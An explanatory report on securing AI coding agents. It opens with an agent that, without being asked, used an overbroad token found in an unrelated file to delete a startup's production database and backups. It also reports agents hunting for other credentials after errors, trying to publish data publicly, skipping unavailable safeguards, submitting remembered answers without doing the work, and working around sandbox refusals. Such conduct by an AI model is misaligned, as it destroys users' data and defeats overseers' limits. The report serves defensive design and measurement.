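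PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its production database on a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. Customers can delete a volume in Railway's dashboard or through its API, which accepts requests from programs. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion of the company's production data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the day after it happened.

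On Friday, April 24, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains and didn't know it could do anything else. The agent sent a single curl request that, within nine seconds, deleted the production volume and the backups that PocketOS could see. The newest remaining copy was three months old.

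When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its behavior is weak evidence of what caused it, but this one fits the facts. The agent took an out-of-scope action and misjudged what it would affect. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules both warned against destructive commands.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees about the request and adds that the token had account scope, the broadest kind Railway offers, and that narrower kinds existed. Crane had written that customers couldn't limit a token by operation, environment or resource. He was wrong about environments, because Railway's *Public API Reference* already described a token valid in only one environment of one project. He seems to have been right about operations,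 since Railway's API tokens differ only in the resources they cover. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope clear.

PocketOS apparently recovered all its data, so later accounts of the incident should replace the earlier ones. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the last few months of data, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, called the loss permanent. Both relied on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. That Sunday he announced that Railway had restored the data, and Railway's chief executive confirmed it to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database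 gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

The restoration took 30 minutes from when the chief executive and Crane got in touch. By then, PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday handing over cars without knowing who had booked them, and Crane had been rebuilding reservations from payment records and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

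### The restriction that would have stopped it

Let *O* be the operations that a credential permits, *R* the resources it covers and *T* the time it expires. A service that checks all three accepts a request for operation *o* on resource *r* at time *t* only if

*o* ∈ *O*, *r* ∈ *R* and *t* < *T*.

For the PocketOS token, *O* and *R* contained everything in the account. The token was also long-lived, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). The request therefore passed, even though it was unrelated to domains.

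Limiting *O* to domain changes would have stopped the deletion, regardless of where the token was stored or what the agent believed about staging. The other restrictions would have helped only under certain conditions.

| Restriction | Effect on the agent's request | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token only for domain changes | refused | Railway's API tokens had no such limit |
| Token only for staging | refused | useless for production domains |
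| Token only for production | probably accepted | the deleted volume was in production |
| Token that expires after an hour | refused, if the token was older than that | each domain change needs a new token |
| Token stored out of the agent's reach | impossible with this token | the agent might find another |
| Deletion delayed by 48 hours | accepted but reversible | somebody has to notice in time |

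PocketOS could have chosen an environment token, but if the domains belonged to production, it would have needed one for production. Separating environments protects production from credentials meant for staging, but not from a credential that has a legitimate use in production.

### Permitted operations and resources

Some services let customers choose which operations a key allows. In July 2026, Twilio (2026), which sells messaging services to developers, extended its restricted keys to one of its conversation products. A customer can now create a key that can read conversations but can't delete users or roles. Many services, however, offer only a choice between reading and writing. Adding a domain is a write, so a general write permission might have allowed the PocketOS deletion too.

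Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes two kinds of token used when a coding agent works with GitHub. The agent's own token permits only actions allowed by both the developer's permissions on the repository and the scopes of the app that connects the agent to GitHub. An administrator who uses the agent therefore doesn't automatically give it administrator rights. The other kind, for actions the app takes in its own name, works only in repositories where somebody has installed the app.

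Restricting a person's access doesn't always restrict their tokens. A Railway customer can control which projects each employee sees, but Railway's *Access groups* warns that a workspace token still reaches every project in the workspace, the space a team shares. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as administrator access. It generally advises choosing the narrowest token that does the job, yet its *Public API* lists the account token, the broadest of all, as best for personal scripts and local development, and most coding agents also run on a developer's own machine.

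A credential can be too broad even when each of its limits looks reasonable. The agent in the orders example has to read orders in production and deploy code in staging. Suppose the shop creates a single token with *O* = {read, deploy} and *R* = {production, staging}. If the service checks the two lists separately, it accepts all four combinations, including a deployment to production. The shop needs two credentials, one for each permitted pair.

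A developer who tests a restricted token should read the response body as well as the status code. Railway's API returns a success code even when it denies a request, and puts the refusal in the body. A script that checks only the status code would wrongly report that a properly restricted token can perform the denied action.

### Expiry

When a user approves an app in a browser through Railway's OAuth login, the app gets an access token that expires after one hour. The user also chooses which workspaces or projects to share with the app. An agent that finds such a token in a file a week later cannot use it.

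Expiry does little to prevent misuse of a credential while the agent is using it. The PocketOS deletion took seconds, so a one-hour limit would have left ample time for it. An app can also request a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without the user. If the agent can read the refresh token, the one-hour limit offers almost no protection.

Deleting an ordinary Railway API token revokes it immediately. When a user withdraws an app's OAuth access, its refresh token stops working immediately, but an access token already issued may remain valid for up to an hour.

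### Separate accounts for staging and production

An organization can rely less on well-chosen scopes if it puts staging and production in different accounts, because even the broadest staging credential then can't reach production resources. On Railway, a company could create a separate workspace for each. According to Railway, a workspace token can't reach other workspaces or the user's personal resources. An account token reaches every workspace the user belongs to, so the separation fails if an account token is left on the developer's machine.

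Separate accounts also make mistakes easier to notice. If the shop's agent confuses staging with production, production rejects the staging token and the agent gets an error.

### Read-only database roles

The database needs its own restriction, because a cloud token's scope has no effect on a database password. In PostgreSQL, every login is a role, and a role can do only what an administrator has granted to it or to everyone. The shop could create a role for report-orders as follows:

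```sql
CREATE ROLE order_reader LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO order_reader;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, item, price, tax)
    ON sales.orders TO order_reader;
```

The administrator sets the role's password separately. The last grant lets the role read four columns of one table. It can't change them or read the delivery note or the customer's address. PostgreSQL's built-in role pg_read_all_data would be simpler to grant, but it can read every table and would expose far more than this task needs.

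A read-only role may still be able to change data in two ways. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes a role's transactions read-only by default, but whoever is logged in can turn it off, so it only prevents accidents. A function that an administrator has defined to run with its owner's rights can also change data, even when a read-only role calls it. The administrator should check which of those functions the role can call.

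With this role and a cloud token valid only in staging, the routes to production look very different:

| Route to production | What the agent can still do there |
|---|---|
| psql, or Python with the database password | read four columns |
| curl, or Python with the cloud token | nothing |
| kubectl | nothing |
| deploy-staging, pointed at production | nothing |
| report-orders, edited by the agent | read four columns |

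None of the seven routes can change production any more, even though the shop hasn't removed any programs or inspected any commands. The agent can still read order data and send it to any destination it can reach, and the code it deploys to staging can use any production credentials stored there.

### How credentials get into a session

The shop gets these results only if the agent can't reach the old password and token. Credentials tend to accumulate on a developer's machine, and few developers could list all of theirs.

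Environment variables are one source of credentials for an agent. Programs inherit them, so a password that a developer set for one program reaches the harness and every command the agent runs. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that a cloud session copies the variables in its configuration at startup, and that any command can read them there too. Everyone who uses the same configuration can also read them. Anthropic has no dedicated secret store for these sessions and advises against putting credentials in the variables.

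Configuration files last longer. The PocketOS token was in one, and projects often keep passwords in a file named .env. A password committed to git is harder to get rid of, because it stays in the project's history after a later commit deletes the file. When Claude Code uploads a local repository to a cloud session, the upload normally includes the history of every branch. On macOS and Linux, the upload leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials, but still includes the last committed version of those files. On native Windows, it includes the uncommitted changes too.

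Login helpers are easy to forget because the developer never handles a token. Some sign the user in through a browser and save the session for later commands. Railway's login command works this way, and Railway recommends it for coding agents running in a user's terminal because the user controls the browser step. But that step happens once, and the saved session stays on the machine. Other helpers, such as ssh-agent, hold a key in memory and use it for any program the same user runs, so blocking access to the key file doesn't stop a coding agent from using the key.

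### Starting a clean session

On the developer's own machine, a Claude Code setting hides listed credentials from sandboxed commands. A settings file can add entries to the list but can't remove another file's, so a downloaded project can't weaken it. A token the developer forgets to list stays readable. A separate setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, strips credentials from the environment of every process Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not.

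It is more reliable to begin with nothing and add what the task needs:

1. Create a container or a new user account with an empty home directory. Saved logins and personal configuration files are then absent.
2. Start the harness with an empty environment, and pass in the few variables it needs by name.
3. Clone the repository again instead of copying the working folder, which may contain password files that git doesn't track.
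4. Add only the restricted credentials made for this task, and don't connect the developer's SSH helper.
5. Revoke any broad token found along the way. Deleting one copy doesn't make the others invalid.

A cloud session of Claude Code does much of this automatically. Each session gets a new virtual machine with a fresh clone of the repository, so tokens and logins that exist only on the developer's computer aren't copied to it. Everything in the repository is copied, including any password someone has committed.

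### The git proxy, step by step

Even a clean session usually needs some access. A credential broker provides it without giving the agent the real credential. With Anthropic's git proxy for cloud sessions, a push works roughly like this:

1. The user connects a GitHub account. Anthropic stores the credential encrypted on its own servers, and it never enters the session's virtual machine.
2. The git program in the virtual machine gets a different credential, which is meant for the proxy.
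3. The agent commits a change and pushes it. Git sends the push to the proxy with the substitute credential.
4. The proxy verifies the credential and examines the push. According to Anthropic, it checks, for example, that the push goes to the configured branch.
5. If the checks succeed, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the push to GitHub. Otherwise the push fails.

The proxy checks the branch before it attaches the token, so a push to a forbidden branch never gets the token that GitHub requires. The proxy also restricts GitHub API requests to repositories that the user attached to the session. It works this way whatever network access the user has chosen, so a session with no other network access can still push to its own branch.

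The proxy permits normal cloning, fetching and work on pull requests (proposals to merge one branch into another). An agent that follows an injected instruction could push harmful code to its own branch and propose merging it. The proxy doesn't check the code, so somebody has to review the proposal.

### Placeholder masking, step by step

The git proxy is designed for one service. Masking works with many, because the broker replaces a piece of text without having to understand the request. Suppose a developer masks a GitHub token in Claude Code's local sandbox:

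1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and puts it in the environment variable where the token would be.
2. A command reads the variable and builds a request that contains the placeholder.
3. The request goes to the sandbox's proxy, which checks that the host is on the list of permitted domains.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and looks for the placeholder. If the developer has approved this host for the token, it inserts the real value.
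5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which sees an ordinary request with a valid token.

The command holds only a placeholder, so it can't print the real token or save it in a log. If the agent sends the placeholder to an unapproved host, that host can't use it.

If the developer hasn't turned on decryption in the proxy, masking fails safely because the server receives the placeholder and rejects it. The list of approved hosts, `injectHosts`, is optional. Without it, the proxy sends the real token to any permitted domain when a request contains the placeholder, so a masked GitHub token could end up at a package site.

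Masking a file carries more risk than masking a variable. On Linux, commands read a copy of the file with the placeholder in it, while on macOS they can't read the file at all. The developer can give a pattern that marks the secret part, so that programs can still read the rest. But if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the entry by default, which leaves the original file readable on Linux. Anthropic recommends blocking access to the file when the pattern might miss a secret.

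Replacing a placeholder with the real key isn't enough for some services. Amazon's cloud requires each request to carry a signature calculated from the request and a secret key, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. Claude Code's proxy detects these requests and signs them again with the real key if the developer has masked both the key and its identifier. It can't re-sign streaming uploads and a few other kinds of request, so those fail.

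Database passwords need a different kind of broker, because most database clients don't use the proxy. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, offers a gateway that opens a port on the agent's machine. The agent connects to this port without a password, and the gateway logs in to the database.

### Why hiding a secret isn't enough

Anthropic describes the principle behind all of these brokers in its advice on secure deployment, where a proxy outside the agent's environment adds the key and the agent makes calls without seeing it. The agent can still make the calls, however. Let *A* be the requests that a credential permits and *B* the requests that the broker forwards with that credential attached. Through the broker, the agent can do anything in

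*A* ∩ *B*.

Masking prevents the agent from taking the credential elsewhere, but the proxy forwards any request to an approved host, which makes *B* almost as large as it can be.

If PocketOS had masked its token and approved Railway's API as a destination, the agent would have sent the placeholder, the proxy would have inserted the real token, and Railway would still have deleted the volume. Masking the shop's cloud token would likewise still let the agent delete a production server with curl. Infisical's gateway keeps the password secret, but the agent can run any query that the database account permits.

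Either the credential or the broker has to exclude dangerous requests. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a sandbox proxy whose policy allows GET requests to GitHub's API and refuses PUT, POST and DELETE. If an agent tries to change a file through the API, the request is refused and the log records its method and path.

A rule about methods and paths would not have worked for Railway, because it would have to permit every request or none. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which the request body specifies the operation. Railway's own examples send every request as a POST to the same address, whether it looks up a name or deletes a volume. A broker for this API has to read the body and permit particular operations by name, such as adding a domain. A wrapper that holds the token and offers only that operation would impose the same limit with less work.

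Railway suggests that agents instead use its MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and access only to the projects the user selects. This is much better than keeping an account token in a file. An agent can still misuse any tool in the set that deletes or overwrites something, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

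### Protections at the service itself

A service can also limit the damage from requests it accepts. These protections apply to any credential, including one that nobody knew about, and they guard against human mistakes too. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the Railway customer antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same API while trying to repair a database.

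Protected branches limit what a credential can change in a code repository. On GitHub, an administrator can require a reviewed pull request before anything enters the main branch. By default, protection also blocks deleting the branch or rewriting its history. Administrators may be exempt unless the rule includes them, so an agent using an administrator's token may be able to bypass it. Mistral AI's agent opens pull requests under the developer's name, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a second person has to give any required approval.

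A deletion lock prevents a resource from being deleted until somebody removes the lock. Microsoft's Azure has one that still lets users read and change the resource. The lock is useful only if the agent's credential can't remove it, so the right to remove locks should belong to a separate administrator. The lock also doesn't protect the resource's contents, so a locked database server will still run a query that deletes every row.

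With delayed deletion, a service accepts the request but keeps the data for a while. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once. When the customer who had deleted the wrong volume asked for help, Railway's staff replied that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay is too short to cover a weekend, so data deleted on Friday afternoon would be gone if nobody noticed until Monday. An immediate alert to a person helps, and Railway did send an email with a link for restoring the volume when someone deleted it from the dashboard.

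Backups are the last protection, so they have to survive the request that destroys the original. Before the incident, Railway had listed among its caveats that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. It now also tells customers that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data, and that they need logical dumps (exports of the database's contents to a file) in case they lose the volume itself. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes one storage product that keeps backups in a vault independent of the volume, so a customer can restore them to a new volume after losing the old one.

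Storing a backup separately is not enough if the same credential can delete both copies. PocketOS recovered because Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite, and the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The token evidently couldn't destroy Railway's own copies. But PocketOS hadn't known it could count on them, and its own fallback was three months old.

The shop can arrange the same protection itself by sending a nightly dump of the production database to a different account. The job that writes the dumps should be able to add new ones but not overwrite or delete old ones, and that account's password should never be on a machine where the agent runs.

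## What the restrictions cost in completed work, money and attention

Restrictions also block actions that an agent needs for legitimate work. Davidovich and colleagues measured this effect in the most detail by testing twelve coding agents under increasingly strict policies. Under the strictest policy, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more per task.

### Twelve agents under three policies

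The tool Boundary-Bench enforces a security policy around an existing benchmark without changing its tasks. The researchers applied it to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a Linux terminal, such as compiling a program, recovering lost work in git or training a small model. Each agent was a fixed pair of model and harness, for example GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

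| Policy | Administrator rights | Writable folders | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | yes | all | whole internet |
| Ordinary user | no | whatever an ordinary user can change | whole internet |
| Strict | no, and no way to regain them | workspace, temporary folders, caches | 205 domains that developers commonly use |

Nobody told the agents about the policy. They encountered it only as ordinary system errors, such as a refused web request or a read-only folder.

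Let *S*(*p*) be a pair's success rate under policy *p*, and *C*(*p*) its average cost per task in model fees. The study reports two changes for each pair:

Δ*S* = *S*(*p*) − *S*(open), and Δ*C* = 100 × (*C*(*p*) − *C*(open)) / *C*(open).

Under the strict policy, the success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows six of the twelve pairs. The last column is the cost of attempting all 89 tasks divided by the average number completed.

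| Model and harness | Success, open → strict | Cost of 89 tasks, open → strict | Cost per completed task, open → strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | $0.21 → $0.32 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | $0.63 → $1.85 |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% → 54.7% | $24.93 → $36.62 | $0.39 → $0.75 |
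| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | $1.74 → $2.82 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% → 65.2% | $215.26 → $290.11 | $3.12 → $5.00 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost and nearly the largest drop in success rate. Anyone choosing a model from an ordinary leaderboard would miss these differences. Under the open policy, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 had similar success rates and cost almost the same. Under the strict policy, their success rates were still similar, but Grok 4.5 cost more than twice as much.

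### Why the loss was concentrated

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict policy. Six required the agent to write to a folder that the policy made read-only, and the seventh required a file from a site that wasn't on the list. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 could be solved. The benchmark's reference solutions still worked for 50 of them. For the other 32, the researchers wrote new solutions that complied with the policy.

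| Tasks | Success, open | Success, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 where the reference solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 where it failed | 70.3% | 54.5% |
| All 82 | 72.5% | 65.1% |

The two groups were about equally difficult under the open policy, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. A reference solution usually follows the conventional method, and when it fails, the policy has removed something that method needs. Limits on files or privileges contributed to the failure in 26 of the 32 tasks, most often because the solution installed software system-wide. Network limits contributed in 17. The two-point drop in the other group is small enough to be chance. Costs averaged 2.59 times the open-policy level in the 32 tasks and 1.14 times in the other 50.

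A team can estimate how much a policy will hinder agents before any agent runs under it, by running its usual build, test and deployment scripts under the planned restrictions. The scripts that fail will show where an agent is likely to struggle.

Most of the drop in success on the 82 tasks came from removing administrator rights. Success fell by 7.4 percentage points in total, and had already fallen by 5.6 points, to 66.9%, under the ordinary-user policy. Many coding agents on developers' machines already run as ordinary users, so limiting their file and network access may lower success by less than 7.4 points. The split between restrictions could have been different if the researchers had added them in another order.

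### What the agents did after a refusal

The agents rarely gave up. Almost all the additional failures were runs that used up their time or ended in a wrong solution.

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

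Successful runs under the restrictions also took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens than successful runs by the same pair on the same task under the open policy.

About a third of the strict-policy runs with complete records included at least one blocked action. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 refusals, and one run had 171. Some were automatic retries, since package installers often repeat a failed download without the model's involvement. The agents never repeated an action that failed because a folder was read-only or a permission was missing, possibly because those errors look more final than a refused web request.

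To find out what the added money was spent on, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times on each of two tasks under each policy, open and strict. The strict policy roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. The researchers read all 200 strict-policy runs and attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, in which the agent rebuilt its tools from source or found substitute data. This percentage comes from one pair of model and agent on two tasks, so it may not apply to the other eleven pairs.

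One task required the statistics package Stan. In 31 of 36 runs, the policy blocked the main sites that distribute it. The agents tried one mirror after another until they found a permitted Ubuntu repository that had the package. In all but two runs, the estimates were correct. Every run still failed, because the agents installed the package where only their own script could find it, and the benchmark also checked whether other programs could use it.

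Another task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset that the strict policy made unavailable. In thirteen runs the agent still submitted the exact number and passed, because the benchmark checked only for that number. In the run that the researchers describe, the agent had not downloaded or counted anything and may have remembered the answer from training. A correct-looking result after access was refused is therefore weak evidence that the agent did the work.

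### A useful habit that tests every gap

An agent that looks for another permitted route is more useful than one that stops at the first error, but the same habit leads it to try any route the restrictions fail to block. Trębacz and colleagues write that optimizing an agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

Anthropic describes two incidents in which an agent tried to work around a failure. In one, the agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In a later one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says that auto mode blocked the attempt to publish.

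Let *P* be all the ways of completing a step, *B* the ones that the boundary blocks, and *A* the ones that the user would accept. A persistent agent eventually tries something in *P* \ *B*, so the search is safe only if

*P* \ *B* ⊆ *A*.

Suppose the shop blocks psql but leaves the original cloud token in the container and the cloud provider on the list of permitted sites. An agent that can't get the tax on each item might ask the developer, or it might use curl and the token to read a stored copy of the production data. Restricting the token to staging would block that route too, and each gap the shop closes makes it safer for the agent to keep trying.

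Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents drop a safeguard when the step that provides it fails, in *The Detour Is the Danger*. When a backup, scan or access check was unavailable, agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when a random step failed. Agents still completed the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

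### Limits of the study

Boundary-Bench measures the drawbacks of restrictions but not how well they protect. If an agent had exploited a flaw in the policy to finish a task, the benchmark would have recorded a success. The results therefore can't show that the strict policy's protection justified its drawbacks, or that Grok 4.5 was safer because its success rate fell less.

The figures come from a single benchmark, with three runs per task and one setting for how much the models reason. Small differences between pairs could be due to chance. The losses for individual pairs are also slightly too high, because a few of the benchmark's checks covered only standard system folders. In one task, agents had built the requested program in a permitted folder, and correcting the check raised the success rate from 0% to 80.6%.

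The researchers also chose not to adapt the list of permitted sites to the tasks. The reference solutions needed 30 domains, and 21 of them weren't on the list. A team would permit the sites its own projects need and would probably lose less.

### Fewer interruptions

The study's baseline was an agent with administrator rights, an open network and no approval prompts. Few organizations would allow that on a machine with access to production. Their realistic alternative to a sandbox is often an agent that asks for approval before each risky command, which can take much more of their staff's attention than a sandbox would.

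The best-known evidence is Anthropic's October 2025 report that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic did not say how many people took part, what work they did or how it counted prompts. The reduction also depended on letting sandboxed commands run without approval, which Claude Code no longer does by default. Auto mode now handles most approvals, so a developer who turns on the sandbox today is unlikely to see the same reduction.

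Other makers report savings too, but they measure different things.

| Source | Comparison | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | sandbox with ordinary approval prompts | 84% fewer prompts |
| Haugland, February 2026 | sandboxed with unsandboxed Cursor agents | 40% fewer stops |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Auto-review with manual approval, both with a sandbox | about 200 times fewer stops for human approval |
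| Anthropic, August 2026 | auto mode users with other users | about 25% more pull requests |

The two sandbox figures differ widely (84% and 40%), so the saving seems to depend heavily on the product and its users. OpenAI's much larger figure mostly reflects its automatic reviewer, because both groups already had the sandbox. In the snapshot of internal use described earlier, Auto-review cut the interruptions that remained with the sandbox from 720 to three. The pull-request figure is the only one that measures output, and it is weak evidence of cause because developers who adopt auto mode may differ from those who don't. All four figures come from companies describing their own products.

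A sandbox also takes attention to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuration. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to full access, which removes the boundary.

### Clear refusal messages

A refusal disrupts an agent's work less when the agent can tell why it was refused and what to do next, as Haugland found with Cursor's agent. Two experiments outside coding measured this effect.

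*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks each tool call against a formal policy. Five Qwen models handled simulated customer-service tasks, and a blocked call returned either a bare refusal or the violated rule with a hint. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested one model on 70 cases that included an attack, comparing a generic refusal with a structured explanation.

| Experiment and measure | Bare refusal | With explanation |
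|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues: blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Sankar and colleagues: tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| *MetaPermit*: task completed after a refusal | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| *MetaPermit*: more than one refusal | 70.0% | 56.25% |

Without any policy checks, the Qwen models completed 72.7% of the tasks, so explanations recovered about half of the completions lost to the checks. But the largest model did worse with explanations (71.2%) than with bare refusals (75.9%), though each task ran only once per condition. In *MetaPermit*, no attack succeeded with either kind of refusal message, because the explanation didn't change what the policy allowed.

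An explicit "no" may also work better than an unexplained error. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models asked for permission and were denied in 268 cases, and they never went on to take the denied action. Given the sample size, the true rate of taking a denied action could still be as high as 1.4%. The denials also answered the models' own questions, which makes them easier to interpret than a failed connection.

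Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends that a refusal include its source, such as a person or a rule, and a statement that the action was not performed. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a stronger version for Codex, in which the agent receives the reason for a denial and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. The agent may continue only by a materially safer route; otherwise it must stop and ask. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. These limits also cap how much an agent can spend if it keeps trying after denials.

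When the shop's proxy refuses a connection to the production database, the agent could receive this message:

```
Not performed. The network policy refused this connection.
The production database is unavailable in this session.
For order data, use report-orders. If it lacks a field you need,
stop and tell the user which field is missing.
```

The message gives an approved route and a next step if that route isn't enough. It doesn't include the option of requesting wider access, which would be reasonable for a missing package site but not for a production database.

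The boundary still has to hold when the agent ignores the message. In 68 of Ma and colleagues' runs, agents kept planning an unprotected action after accurate feedback that the protection was missing. Guidance on safe alternatives helped some models. For one, the share of tasks completed with protections intact was 22.2 percentage points higher with this guidance than with blocking alone.

### Planned exceptions

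If the same harmless action keeps needing approval, OpenAI advises changing the restrictions instead of continuing to review the action. It suggests adding precise command rules and specific writable folders. In its own deployment, OpenAI permits known development folders and expected network destinations in advance, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

An exception is worth planning when the need is predictable and a narrow permission meets it, because someone can then review it once before the work starts instead of judging it mid-task. The Boundary-Bench results suggest starting with software that a project always needs, which can go into the container image so the agent doesn't need administrator rights to install it. Access to package sites or a private mirror comes next. Only one of the 89 tasks was impossible because of the network limits alone, since agents could usually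 get what they needed from another permitted site. In those cases, listing the right site mainly saves the time and money the agent would spend finding a substitute.

An exception is harder to justify when it grants much more access than the task needs. The production password would let the agent read the missing tax figures immediately, but also change every order. Adding a tax column to report-orders takes a developer a little time once, and no later task has to stop because those figures are missing.

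## A combined configuration for one task, and how to test it

Once report-orders prints the tax on each item, the orders task no longer requires the production password. The shop can then give the agent a full shell in a session that cannot change production. Setting this up takes six steps.

### Building the arrangement

1. Separate the two environments. The shop moves staging into its own cloud account and issues a deployment token that is valid only there. For production, it creates the read-only database role. It then revokes the old token and changes the old password, so forgotten copies stop working.
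2. Remove inherited credentials. A launcher script starts each session with an empty home directory and passes in only the environment variables the harness needs.
3. Put the whole harness in an isolated environment. Each task gets a new container with a fresh clone of the repository, the build tools and a test database of made-up orders. The container shares no folders with the developer's machine, so the agent's work leaves it only as git commits.
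4. Permit a few destinations: the package mirror, the model provider, the two wrapper services and a git proxy that accepts pushes only to the session's own branch. Deploy-staging installs only finished builds, so the build server needs the git proxy to get the agent's commits.
5. Expose the two permitted operations through brokers. The report-orders service takes an order number and returns four columns. The deploy-staging service takes a commit ID and installs that version in staging. Both keep their credentials outside the container.
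6. Keep the skill as guidance for what no boundary can check, such as whether the corrected totals are right.

Between steps 2 and 5, neither program works, so the shop should have both services running before it moves any developer to the new setup.

The services also have to authenticate their callers. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that missing access control was the most common failure the company's security testers found. Several agents held one person's credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes a signed record that ties an agent to one task and specifies its resources, tools, duration and approval mode. A small team could get much of that benefit from a session key that works only with the two services and the git proxy and expires when the task ends. The only other credential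 in the container would be the login for the model provider.

Like the staging servers, the build server runs the agent's code outside the container, so it also needs its own short list of allowed network destinations and should hold no production credentials.

### Which boundary stops which route

In the table, "stops" means the boundary prevents the agent from changing production by that route even if the other boundaries in the row fail. A dash means no effect. The last two rows cover harm other than changes to production.

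| Route | Narrow credentials | Clean start | Container | Destination list | Brokers | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| psql | stops | stops | – | stops | – | discourages |
| Python with a database library | stops | stops | – | stops | – | discourages |
| curl | stops | stops | – | stops | – | discourages |
| Python with a web library | stops | stops | – | stops | – | discourages |
| kubectl | stops | stops | – | stops | – | discourages |
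| deploy-staging, pointed at production | stops | – | – | – | stops | discourages |
| report-orders, edited by the agent | stops | stops | – | stops | stops | discourages |
| Copying source code out | – | – | – | stops, except to listed services | – | discourages |
| Altering files used by trusted programs | – | – | stops, except for committed files | – | stops, for files the git proxy refuses | discourages |

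Narrow credentials work only if the agent can't find broader ones, such as the developer's own administrator login, so the clean start is still necessary. The container doesn't help with the first seven rows, because a remote database accepts a valid password from anywhere. It does help with the last row, and it makes a clean start much easier to arrange.

Five of the routes have three boundaries each. If each boundary had a 5% chance of being misconfigured and the mistakes were independent, all three would fail in about one in 8,000 setups. For deploy-staging, which has only two boundaries, both would fail in one in 400. But real mistakes are often related. An administrator who thinks a production server belongs to staging may get the token, the destination list and the broker wrong for the same reason.

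The last two rows have exceptions because the agent's work has to leave the container. The model provider receives whatever code the agent reads, and Anthropic points out that isolation doesn't change this. The shop has to rely on its contract with the provider or use a model it runs itself. Commits can also include settings files for editors and harnesses, though not Git hooks. The git proxy can refuse any push that changes those files, and a developer can then make such changes by hand.

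### Apache Magpie's layers

The maintainers of Apache Magpie faced a harder version of this problem, since their users read unpublished vulnerability reports with an agent on their own machines. Apache Magpie describes four layers:

- Layer 0 is a launcher that strips inherited environment variables.
- Layer 1 is Claude Code's sandbox, which keeps shell commands out of most of the home directory and away from unlisted hosts.
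- Layer 2 is a set of permission rules that keep the agent's built-in tools away from credential files and refuse commands such as curl.
- Layer 3 requires a person to confirm actions that other people can see, such as pushing code.

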